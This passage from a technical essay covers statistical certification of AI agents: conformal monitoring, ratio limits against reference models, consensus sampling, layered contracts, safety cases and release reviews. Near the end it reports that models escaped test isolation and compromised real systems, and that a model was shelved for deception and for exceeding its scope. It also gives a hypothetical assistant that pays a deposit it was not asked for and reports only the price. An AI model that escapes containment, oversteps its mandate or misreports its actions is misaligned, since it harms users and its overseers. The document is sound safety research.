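With a budget $\delta$ of 5%, $H$ = 20 steps and an increase $\eta$ of 2 percentage points per step, the limit rises to 45%. The developer can restore the 5% guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, but only after proving that $\eta$ is below $\delta/H$ (0.25 percentage points here). Tests can't prove this, because each one shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers found.

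### Collecting evidence during use

If calibration data can go out of date, the operator can keep collecting evidence from the system itself. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that runs its own medical model and updates it weekly. The hospital's contract requires that a rule-based checker flag no more than 5% of the released answers. This limit must hold at that hospital throughout, not just on average across many hospitals.

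The method starts with 15 possible thresholds for releasing an answer and keeps a running number, called wealth, for each. Wealth starts at 1. Each time a threshold would have released an answer, the method updates its wealth:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1 - \lambda(L-\alpha)\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is 1 if the checker flags the answer and 0 otherwise, α is the risk budget, and λ is the size of the bet, set before the outcome is known. With a 5% risk budget and a bet of 0.5, a clean answer raises wealth by 2.5% and a flagged answer cuts it by 47.5%. It therefore takes about 26 clean answers to offset one flagged answer.

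If a threshold's true failure rate is above the budget, its wealth tends to shrink, and the chance that its wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, no matter how often the operator checks it. The method can therefore certify a threshold as soon as its wealth reaches $1/\delta$, without fixing the length of the test in advance. It uses the most permissive certified threshold and withholds every answer if none is certified.

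This flexibility makes certification slower. When a $\delta$ of 5% is shared among 15 thresholds, the basic version requires a wealth of 600, which takes 260 clean answers in a row at a bet of 0.5. A test of one threshold with a length fixed in advance needs only 59 clean answers.

The proof also allows the failure rate among released answers to exceed the budget by an amount that shrinks as the system releases more. The rate never exceeded the budget in 480 simulated streams from eight benchmarks. In the main comparison, with budgets of 5% to 25%, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers. It also stayed within budget in five trials on models that received further training between rounds. In 16 tests that put the cases in a deliberately difficult order, it never exceeded the budget, but it released no answers in nine of them. Adaptive conformal inference released answers in all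 16 but exceeded the budget in 15.

### Withdrawing a certificate

In the basic version, a certificate is permanent. This is safe only if a threshold that was once safe stays safe, and a model update or a new group of users could make it unsafe. A second version withdraws every certificate at scheduled restarts, after which each threshold must qualify again. Requalifying takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

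Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds when conditions change moderately and every 200 to 500 when the operator updates the model aggressively. With a restart every 200 rounds, the system would withhold everything at least half the time. With a longer interval, a threshold that becomes unsafe just after it qualifies can stay in use until the next restart. Khosravi and Huo therefore also recommend watching the recent failure rate and restarting early if the confidence scores become less accurate.

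### The feedback this requires

The method requires data on whether answers were acceptable, including answers it withheld. Without the withheld ones, there is no evidence about any threshold more permissive than the current one. Results can arrive late, and a random sample is enough, but if the operator checks only one answer in ten, certification may take up to ten times as long.

Kotte proves that feedback only on released outputs can't support a guarantee that holds at every moment under arbitrary change. Khosravi and Huo's method stays valid with such feedback because they assume that safe thresholds remain safe between restarts, but it can't move to a more permissive threshold.

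Their checker is a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same input, and they leave fallible judges to future work. Agents raise a further problem that these single-answer tests avoid. A person can read a withheld answer and decide whether it was right, but once the monitor blocks an agent's action, nobody can observe how the episode would have continued. The operator could simulate the rest, but the evidence would again depend on how closely the simulation matches real use.

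With monitoring of this kind, part of verification happens after deployment. Before release, the developer can check the monitor's code, how accurate the labels are, how quickly they arrive, and what the system does when no threshold qualifies. The developer can find out whether the failure rate is within the limit under real conditions only as outcomes accumulate. The envelope therefore has to specify what the system may do in the meantime. For the payments assistant, this could mean saving emails to unapproved recipients as drafts for the user to send.

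That period could be long. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, 15 thresholds and the same bet, certification would take about 12,800 clean episodes, or three and a half years for a user who has ten a day. Pooling the results of 1,000 such users would cut this to less than two days, but the limit would then apply to the average user. Someone who often writes about medical appointments could have a leak rate much higher than the limit.

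## Bounding a model by a safer reference model

Certifying a new assistant on its own record can take years of safe operation, but its developer may already have an older version with such a record, which can serve as a reference model. The developer compares each output's probability under the two models and withholds outputs that are much more probable under the new one. This limits how the system samples, so nobody has to list the bad outputs.

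### Three actions and a limit of 3

The comparison uses the likelihood ratio, which is the new model's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $x$ divided by the old model's:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

Suppose an invoice arrives, and the payments assistant can save a draft payment, ask the user, or pay at once. The developer sets the ratio limit, β, to 3. All the numbers are invented.

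| Action | Old model | New model | Ratio | Chance of release if proposed | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 100% | 0.455 |
| Ask the user | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 100% | 0.455 |
| Pay at once | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 | 15% | 0.091 |

Rejection sampling enforces the limit. The new model proposes an action, and the software releases it with probability β divided by the ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. If the software rejects the action, the model proposes another. Of 1,000 proposals, 400 are immediate payments, and the software releases 60 of them along with the other 600 actions. Immediate payments therefore make up 60 of 660 released actions, or 9.1%.

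That is 4.5 times the old model's rate, although the limit is 3, because redrawing fills the places of the 340 rejected proposals. If the software did nothing after a rejection, the assistant would pay at once for 6% of invoices, which is exactly three times the old rate. In that version, the same bound holds for any set of outputs $U$:

$$P_{\text{system}}(U) \le \beta\, P_{\text{old}}(U)$$

If the old model puts personal data in 1 of 10,000 emails, the limited system does so in at most 3 of 10,000. This limit holds without a judge having to recognize personal data.

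### Choosing the limit from the old model's record

A limit of 3 is arbitrary unless the developer knows how much harm it allows. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose the limit using labeled actions from the old model. They call each model a policy, meaning anything that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation.

1. Run the safe policy and label its actions. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 invoices. The old model paid 20 of them at once, and 10 of those were duplicates that it should not have paid.
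2. Train the new policy by any method, on separate data.
3. For each possible limit, weight every calibration case by its probability under the limited new policy divided by its probability under the old one. At a limit of 3, an immediate payment counts as about 4.5 cases and a draft as 0.65.
4. Estimate the limited policy's risk from the weighted cases.
5. Start with a very low limit and raise it until the estimate exceeds the risk budget, then keep the last limit that passed.
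6. Use rejection sampling to run the new policy under that limit.

The estimate in step 4 is

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}$$

where $w_i$ is a case's weight, $\ell_i$ is its loss and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The extra terms assume that the next action has the largest weight and is a complete failure. For the invoices, the estimate is 3.4% at a limit of 2, 5.0% at 3 and 6.4% at 4. With a 5% budget and only whole numbers to choose from, the developer picks 3. With no limit, the new model would wrongly pay about 20% of invoices.

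Unlike the thresholds in ordinary conformal risk control, a stricter ratio limit can increase the loss, since the new policy may be safer than the old one in some respects. Searching upward from the most cautious limit partly makes up for it. The proven bound on the expected loss is

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen limit when one calibration case replaces another. If ε is 2%, a 5% budget becomes a bound of 6.9%. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use an approximation in practice.

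### What the experiments tested

The medical experiment used about 4,850 health questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, another model split them into separate claims, and a filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. For 20 budgets between 0.5% and 10%, the method kept the average loss at or below the budget and retained at least as many true claims as two other methods. This result supports the extended form of conformal risk control, but the experiment applied a threshold to confidence scores and did not limit any likelihood ratio.

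The other experiments did limit the ratio. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which records to label next, and here it favored those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues started with 48 records from each of three datasets (robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and medical spending) and had the algorithm choose ten more. They marked unusual records as probably off limits. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the allowed 20% while prediction error fell, in some cases further than with no limit.

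The biomolecular experiment used no real molecules, only an artificial scoring function that imitates protein design. A 14-million-parameter model proposed 32-symbol sequences, and some of these sequences were infeasible. Over 20 rounds of training without a limit, the infeasible share rose above 80%. The limit kept that share within the chosen budget, and budgets above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit did, probably because the model made fewer infeasible attempts.

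A 60% failure rate is tolerable when a failure only wastes one evaluation. None of these experiments tested an agent that sends messages or moves money, where the allowed failure rate has to be hundreds of times lower.

The method also assumes that situations keep coming from the same source and only the policy changes. An agent can violate this assumption, because a new policy that writes different emails will get different replies. The developer must also know the probability that each policy gives to an action, which providers of rented models often don't disclose. The old policy must give a nonzero probability to every action the new one might take. Softmax ensures this for nearly all outputs, but if truncation sets an action's probability to zero, the limited system can never take that action.

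### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

The reference can be a separate model rather than an older version of the same system. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly.

A capable general model $L$ drafts an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$. The software releases the answer if $L(y\mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}$ times $G(y)$, the probability the guide gives to the same text. The developer sets $k$, the allowance per token. After $T$ failed drafts, the system declines to answer. Each draft can add at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ to the chance of releasing $y$, so for every possible prompt,

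$$P(\text{system releases } y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y)$$

If an attacker's prompt makes the general model very likely to explain tax fraud, it also raises the ratio, so the software rejects the explanation. An explanation can get through only if the general model is unlikely to produce one in response to the prompt.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 184-million-parameter guide. Capping the probability of each off-domain answer in their test set at 1 in 100,000 required rejecting 15% of acceptable medical answers. The share of benchmark questions that the model answered correctly and whose reference answer the filter accepted fell from 73.4% with no cap to 66.7% with that cap, and to 47.7% with a cap of 1 in 10 billion. Allowing five drafts instead of one roughly halved the false rejections at many settings and loosened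 the bound only fivefold.

The cap applies to each answer separately. If 100,000 different off-domain answers each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the system could go off topic every time. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can feasibly add up the bounds for all forbidden text, so they certify a finite set of examples.

A guide that ignores the prompt can also accept an answer that doesn't fit the question. A tax chatbot's guide might accept "Once a year" as an answer to "How often should I shower?" because it is a sensible answer about filing taxes. A small guide may fail to distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot's guide could release the wrong advice about a drug even if it blocks poems.

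### Agreement among several models

Sometimes a developer has several models and doesn't know which of them to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that at least $s$ of the $k$ models are safe. Their algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it, and asks all the models for the probability of that output. It then releases the output with probability

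$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

Suppose two of three models are safe. If an output has probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 under the three models, the algorithm releases it 90% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.4, the algorithm releases it less than 1% of the time. After $R$ rejections, the algorithm gives no answer.

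With $R$ rounds, the algorithm's risk for any set of bad outputs is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. If each round has a 10% chance of releasing an output, four rounds leave 66% of prompts unanswered. Thirty rounds reduce this to 4%, but the risk bound is then 30 times the safest models' average.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on the risk that a picture encodes a credit card number, which nobody can reliably detect by looking. Two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third hid the number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling did not leak it on any of 30 prompts. It gave no answer on 37% of prompts with one round, but answered every prompt with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same image model and therefore agreed completely. With only 30 prompts,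 the true leak rate could still be as high as 12%.

The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. One answer can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits on average, or 2 bits with three rounds, so 34 answers could be enough to leak a 67-bit card number. A jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) often works on many models, which violates the assumption that $s$ of them are safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, proposes recording the acceptance probabilities after failed rounds to identify which models are unsafe for a task.

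### How safe the reference has to be

Under a ratio limit, the new model's failure rate can be as high as the reference's rate multiplied by the limit. With a limit of 3, the bound guarantees that the payments assistant leaks in at most 1 episode in 1,000 only if the old model leaks in at most 1 in 3,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 9,000 episodes without a leak, three times as many as testing the new model directly. The simple bound therefore saves work only if the old model already has such a record, or if the developer uses it as the reference for several new models.

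The record must also come from the conditions the new system will face. If a hidden instruction in an email makes both models leak an address half the time, the ratio is 1 and the software releases every leak. Emde and colleagues' guide avoids this failure because it doesn't take the email as input. Its safety also comes from its training data rather than a clean record, since a model trained only on medical text has had little chance to learn about tax fraud.

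### Long outputs

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between two models multiply. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token email 1.1 times the probability that the old one does, the ratio for the whole email is about 190 million. With a fixed limit of 3 on this ratio, the system would almost never release the email, even if it were harmless.

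Emde and colleagues solve this by letting the limit grow with length, which works only if the guide assigns forbidden text a low enough probability. With $k = 3$, the limit grows eightfold per token. If the guide gives off-domain tokens an average probability of 1 in 100, the bound for a 20-token answer is about $10^{-22}$. If the average is 1 in 5, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't constrain the probability. Consensus sampling has no such adjustment, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the algorithm would rarely answer.

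They expect more overlap when there are few possible answers, as in yes-or-no decisions. This suggests applying ratio limits to an agent's tool requests rather than its prose. But a model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it requests a transfer. The probability of that request is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and a developer can only estimate that sum by running the model many times.

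### When the new behavior is the improvement

A high ratio means that an action is new, but not necessarily harmful. Suppose the new assistant notices that the account number on an invoice has changed since last month and asks the user to phone the supplier. It does this for half of these invoices, while the old model did it for 1 in 10,000. The ratio is 5,000, so a limit of 3 blocks the warning more than 99.9% of the time, and the assistant usually does one of the things the old model would have done instead.

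Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They cite a random number generator that looked elegant enough for NIST to make it a standard and later turned out to contain a backdoor. This is a good argument for code and encryption, where a hidden flaw can do great damage, but it is much weaker when the model's output is a question to the user.

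Calibration relaxes the limit slowly. With 1,000 labeled cases and a 5% budget, Prinster and colleagues' formula lets an action become at most about 53 times as common as before, even if the old model never broke a rule. The warning would appear for about 0.5% of the suspicious invoices. The developer can label those cases, add them to the calibration data and raise the limit in the next round. Meanwhile, most users won't get the warning.

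A developer can avoid some of this delay by limiting only the actions that can do damage. The software can always release questions to the user, apply the ratio limit to transfers, and do nothing after a rejection. Transfers then still can't exceed β times their old rate, and the assistant can give its warning from the first day.

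## From separate evidence to a release decision

By now the developer of the payments assistant may have a code review of the transfer cap, a miss rate for the judge that reads emails, and 3,000 clean test episodes. Each result covers one part of the system and depends on other parts working. For example, the transfer cap holds only if the clock is right. Whoever approves the release has to work out what the combined evidence supports.

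### Contracts between layers

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it then delivers. For the transfer cap, the assumption is that every transfer passes through the monitor and that the clock and transfer record are correct. The guarantee is that no recipient gets more than $500 a day. In the probabilistic version, the guarantee holds with a stated probability whenever the assumption is true. Contracts form a chain when one component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption.

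Saddek Bensalem and eight colleagues propose such a chain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot in a care home to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods.

- **User layer.** Before the robot senses anything, this layer compares its plan with the instruction and the home's policies. It rejects a plan that omits the water or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
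- **Operational layer.** This layer uses sensor data to check that the robot is inside its operational design domain (ODD). Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer removes that visit. It allows a dim corridor at reduced speed.
- **Functional layer.** While the robot moves, this layer keeps checking distances and forces. If a resident steps into the corridor, the robot stops.

The argument for three layers is that the necessary information becomes available at different times. The robot can't tell from its instruction that room 15 is closed, or from a sensor reading at the door who will step into the corridor a minute later. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design with fewer separately certified stages must either leave one kind of danger unchecked or hide the same three stages inside one component. This is convincing for a robot, but an email assistant has no moving arm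 to control, so checking the task and each action might be enough.

The operational layer can also restrict the agent without stopping it. It sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how much it may do before a checkpoint. If the transfer record became slow, the layer could limit the payments assistant to drafting payments instead of paying bills.

### Three layers at 95%

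Suppose each of the three layers works in 95% of episodes. How the developer measured those figures determines what they imply for the whole system.

The developer might have measured the operational layer only on episodes that passed the user layer, and the functional layer only on episodes that passed both. The figures are then conditional, and they multiply:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU} = 0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

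If the developer measured each layer separately, the failures might never coincide. In 1,000 episodes each layer fails in 50, so as many as 150 episodes could be unsafe. The separate figures alone therefore guarantee only

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 = 0.85$$

The true figure could be as high as 95% if all the failures fall in the same 50 episodes.

The paper also gives a tighter bound that adds back the overlap between every pair of layers, but that bound is wrong. In the paper's example, it gives a minimum of 83.0%, which is higher than the 82.6% the exact formula gives from the same inputs. Li warned about this mistake for chains of three or more stages. Adding back only two of the three overlaps gives a valid minimum of 81%.

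None of these figures is close to what the payments assistant needs. To keep leaks to 1 episode in 1,000, three equally reliable layers can each fail in at most 1 episode in 3,000. Showing that takes about 9,000 clean episodes per layer, as it does with a reference model, so contracts don't reduce the testing needed before a first release. They do help the developer identify which layer failed. A layer of exact code also uses none of the failure allowance, as long as its assumptions hold.

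### Open problems and objections

Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates", mainly because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, and errors in the estimates add up. If each of the three 95% figures might be two points too high, the guaranteed overall figure drops from 85% to 79%. Confidence drops in the same way. If three limits each hold with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three hold is only 85%.

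Changing conditions are another open problem. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is even slightly false. The paper proposes contracts that weaken in proportion to the deviation, but this requires a measure of distance between behaviors, and no such measure exists for differences in meaning. For example, "Pay Sam $50" and "Pay Sam $500" differ by one character, but the second instruction pays him ten times as much.

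The framework also covers only one agent at a time. The user layer checks instructions from one person, so it can't certify messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified human.

The paper also responds to alternative views. Some researchers would rather train safe behavior into the model. The paper presents training as a complement to contracts that probably can't replace them, because certification needs parts that someone can check separately. Others want yes-or-no guarantees, which the paper favors where possible but describes as out of reach for a whole system with random outputs and noisy sensors. Sequential checks take time, so the proposal is meant for agents whose planning takes longer than the checks.

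The most important practical objection is that a layer could satisfy its contract by blocking everything. The paper acknowledges that its framework has no theory of this trade-off between blocking and usefulness. A developer can partly fix the problem by adding a usefulness guarantee, such as a maximum false-block rate.

Khlaaf has a more basic objection to failure rates. Hardware parts wear out at random, at rates an engineer can measure, but software fails because of faults in its design. She argues that measuring random failures is infeasible for software and unlikely to expose those faults. For the payments assistant, a failure rate is still meaningful as a measure of how often users' requests trigger a fault. But it holds only for that mix of requests, and it doesn't identify what the developer should repair.

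### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case puts the evidence into an argument that a reviewer can challenge. Richard and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and an argument for why test results support a claim about the system in use. They consider this argument the weakest part of a safety case for agents.

Here is a sketch for the payments assistant, with invented evidence:

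| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than $500 a day | Code review; test transfers of −$1, $500 and $501, and two at the same moment | Every transfer passes through the monitor; the clock and record are correct | One person may have two accounts |
| The assistant sends and pays nothing after revocation | Code review; 200 tests that revoke access during a task | The monitor receives the revocation before the next action | An email may already be on its way |
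| At most 1 episode in 1,000 leaks personal data to an unapproved recipient | 3,000 different episodes without a leak, with the monitor running | Real emails resemble the test emails; labelers recognize personal data; the model behaves the same outside tests | Few test emails concerned health; attackers may plant instructions |
| Transfers stop if the clock or record fails | Tests that disconnect each one | The software detects the failure | A wrong clock may look like a working one |

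Suppose a reviewer follows up the doubt about health and finds that only 6 of the 3,000 test emails mentioned it. If 2% of real emails do, there should have been about 60. All 3,000 tests were clean, but six are too few to rule out a leak rate of 39% on emails that mention health. That rate would mean a leak in about 8 of every 1,000 episodes overall, so the claim fails.

The developer could test more health emails, or have the assistant save every email addressed to an unapproved recipient as a draft. Either way, someone still has to decide whether to release the assistant, and Richard and colleagues note that this decision also depends on need, cost and schedule.

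### Agents that left their test environments

An assumption can also fail during testing, before release. In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the full capabilities of its models. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The evaluation was acceptable only under the condition of use that the models couldn't reach real systems. When that condition failed, the reduced safeguards left little else to stop them.

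On September 20 a research agent gained limited internet access during training. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Isolation had failed again. This time the monitor worked, but the response was slow.

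OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that acts once a second could take 35 more actions in that time, compared with 9,000 in two and a half hours.

Richard and colleagues report that Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed failures in its evaluation program in July 2026 that involved cyber capabilities.

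### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the company's current process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
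| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work | Training for good behavior, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Training for good behavior, classifiers, investigations after the fact |

Moving a model to internal use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. Beforehand, OpenAI tests whether the model evades safety restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves.

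These protections overlap, so any one of them might stop a given harm, whereas every layer of the care-home robot has to work. If three overlapping protections independently miss 5% of dangerous actions each, 1 dangerous action in 8,000 gets past all three, but this rises to 1 in 20 if they all miss the same actions. Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on the robot. When its layers fail together, the chance that they all work is higher, so the 85% bound is only too cautious.

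According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends approval, more testing or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The company has been rewriting these rules since August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its Astra model might reach the framework's highest level of cyber risk.

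OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, also proposes starting the safety argument well before release, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That description is fair, since the document contains early guidelines, not a finished case that an outsider could check.

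### A model that failed its review

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Alyssa Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other how it reported what it had done.

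Fixed rules would miss much of this behavior. Suppose a user asks the payments assistant to find out what a plumber charges, but it also books the plumber and pays a $200 deposit. The deposit is under the cap and the user hasn't revoked access, so the assistant breaks none of the fixed rules. If it then reports only the price, the user may not notice the payment for weeks.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a commercially important release. But comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't show whether it meets an envelope's fixed limit, because both models could meet the limit or both could exceed it.

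### Outside assessors

A company that reviews its own model has an interest in releasing it, so OpenAI has given outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, staff interviews, a dispute procedure, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

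This access matters most for the assumptions and doubts in a safety case. An outsider with only a chat window can count bad answers, but needs internal records to check whether every action passed through a monitor. But each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so if one finds no problems with the monitor, that is little evidence about the training data.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document much of what an envelope contains. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the technical file must state the system's intended purpose, its limits, the foreseeable unintended outcomes and the human oversight arrangements. It must also include dated and signed test reports. Developers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. These thresholds closely resemble tolerated failure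 rates, but the Act doesn't specify what the rates should be.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The payments assistant would probably never be covered, since the list includes credit scoring but not ordinary payments.

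Developers of general-purpose models must already document the tasks a model is intended for, the kinds of systems it can go into, and its acceptable-use policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this second duty to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) presents the framework as its way of showing compliance with the EU's code of practice and a California law.

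It is unclear whether the Act covers the July incidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, which could exempt the escaped agents. The exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which might describe the incidents because they involved Hugging Face's real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

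### Changes that void an approval

A safety case for one version says little about the next until someone works out which claims the change affects. Bensalem and colleagues would keep the structure of the contracts when a developer replaces the model, but estimate all the probabilities again from new runs. For the payments assistant, common changes would have these effects:

| Change | What it undermines | What the developer repeats |
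|---|---|---|
| New model version | The leak rate; the judge's calibration | Calibration, then all 3,000 episodes |
| Edited prompt | The leak rate | All 3,000 episodes |
| New tool | The list of permitted actions; every claim that the assistant has no tool for something | The whole safety case |
| New group of users, or a new language | The match between tests and use | Episodes drawn from the new group |
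| No declared change | The match between tests and use, as the assistant's memory and its users' habits change | A fresh sample before a fixed expiry date |

The transfer cap still holds if the model or prompt changes, because its code doesn't depend on either. But a new tool can bypass the cap. For example, if the assistant gets a tool for buying gift cards, money can leave the account without a call to the transfer function.

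Conditional probabilities go out of date more easily than separate ones. If the developer changes the user layer, different plans reach the other layers, so the conditional probabilities for those layers are out of date even though their code hasn't changed.

Rerunning the test episodes after every prompt edit may be cheap. An airline task without a monitor cost $0.32 in tests by He and colleagues, and at that rate 3,000 episodes would cost $960. Labeling is the main expense, because a person would need 50 hours to check the resulting emails for personal data at one minute each.

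Some approval rules leave more to judgment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. Under such a rule, a developer who considers a one-line prompt edit immaterial would see no need for an update, even if the edit raised the leak rate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek authorization for future changes in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, the test method and pass criteria for each, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require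 a new assessment of a high-risk system for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

A plan for the payments assistant might allow a new model version after 3,000 clean episodes, with no more than 5% of acceptable emails blocked. New tools and new groups of users would always need new approval. The plan should also limit how many versions the developer may try. A version whose leak rate is just over the limit has about a 5% chance of passing, so if the developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the chance of any passing at 5%, each version would need about 6,000 clean episodes.
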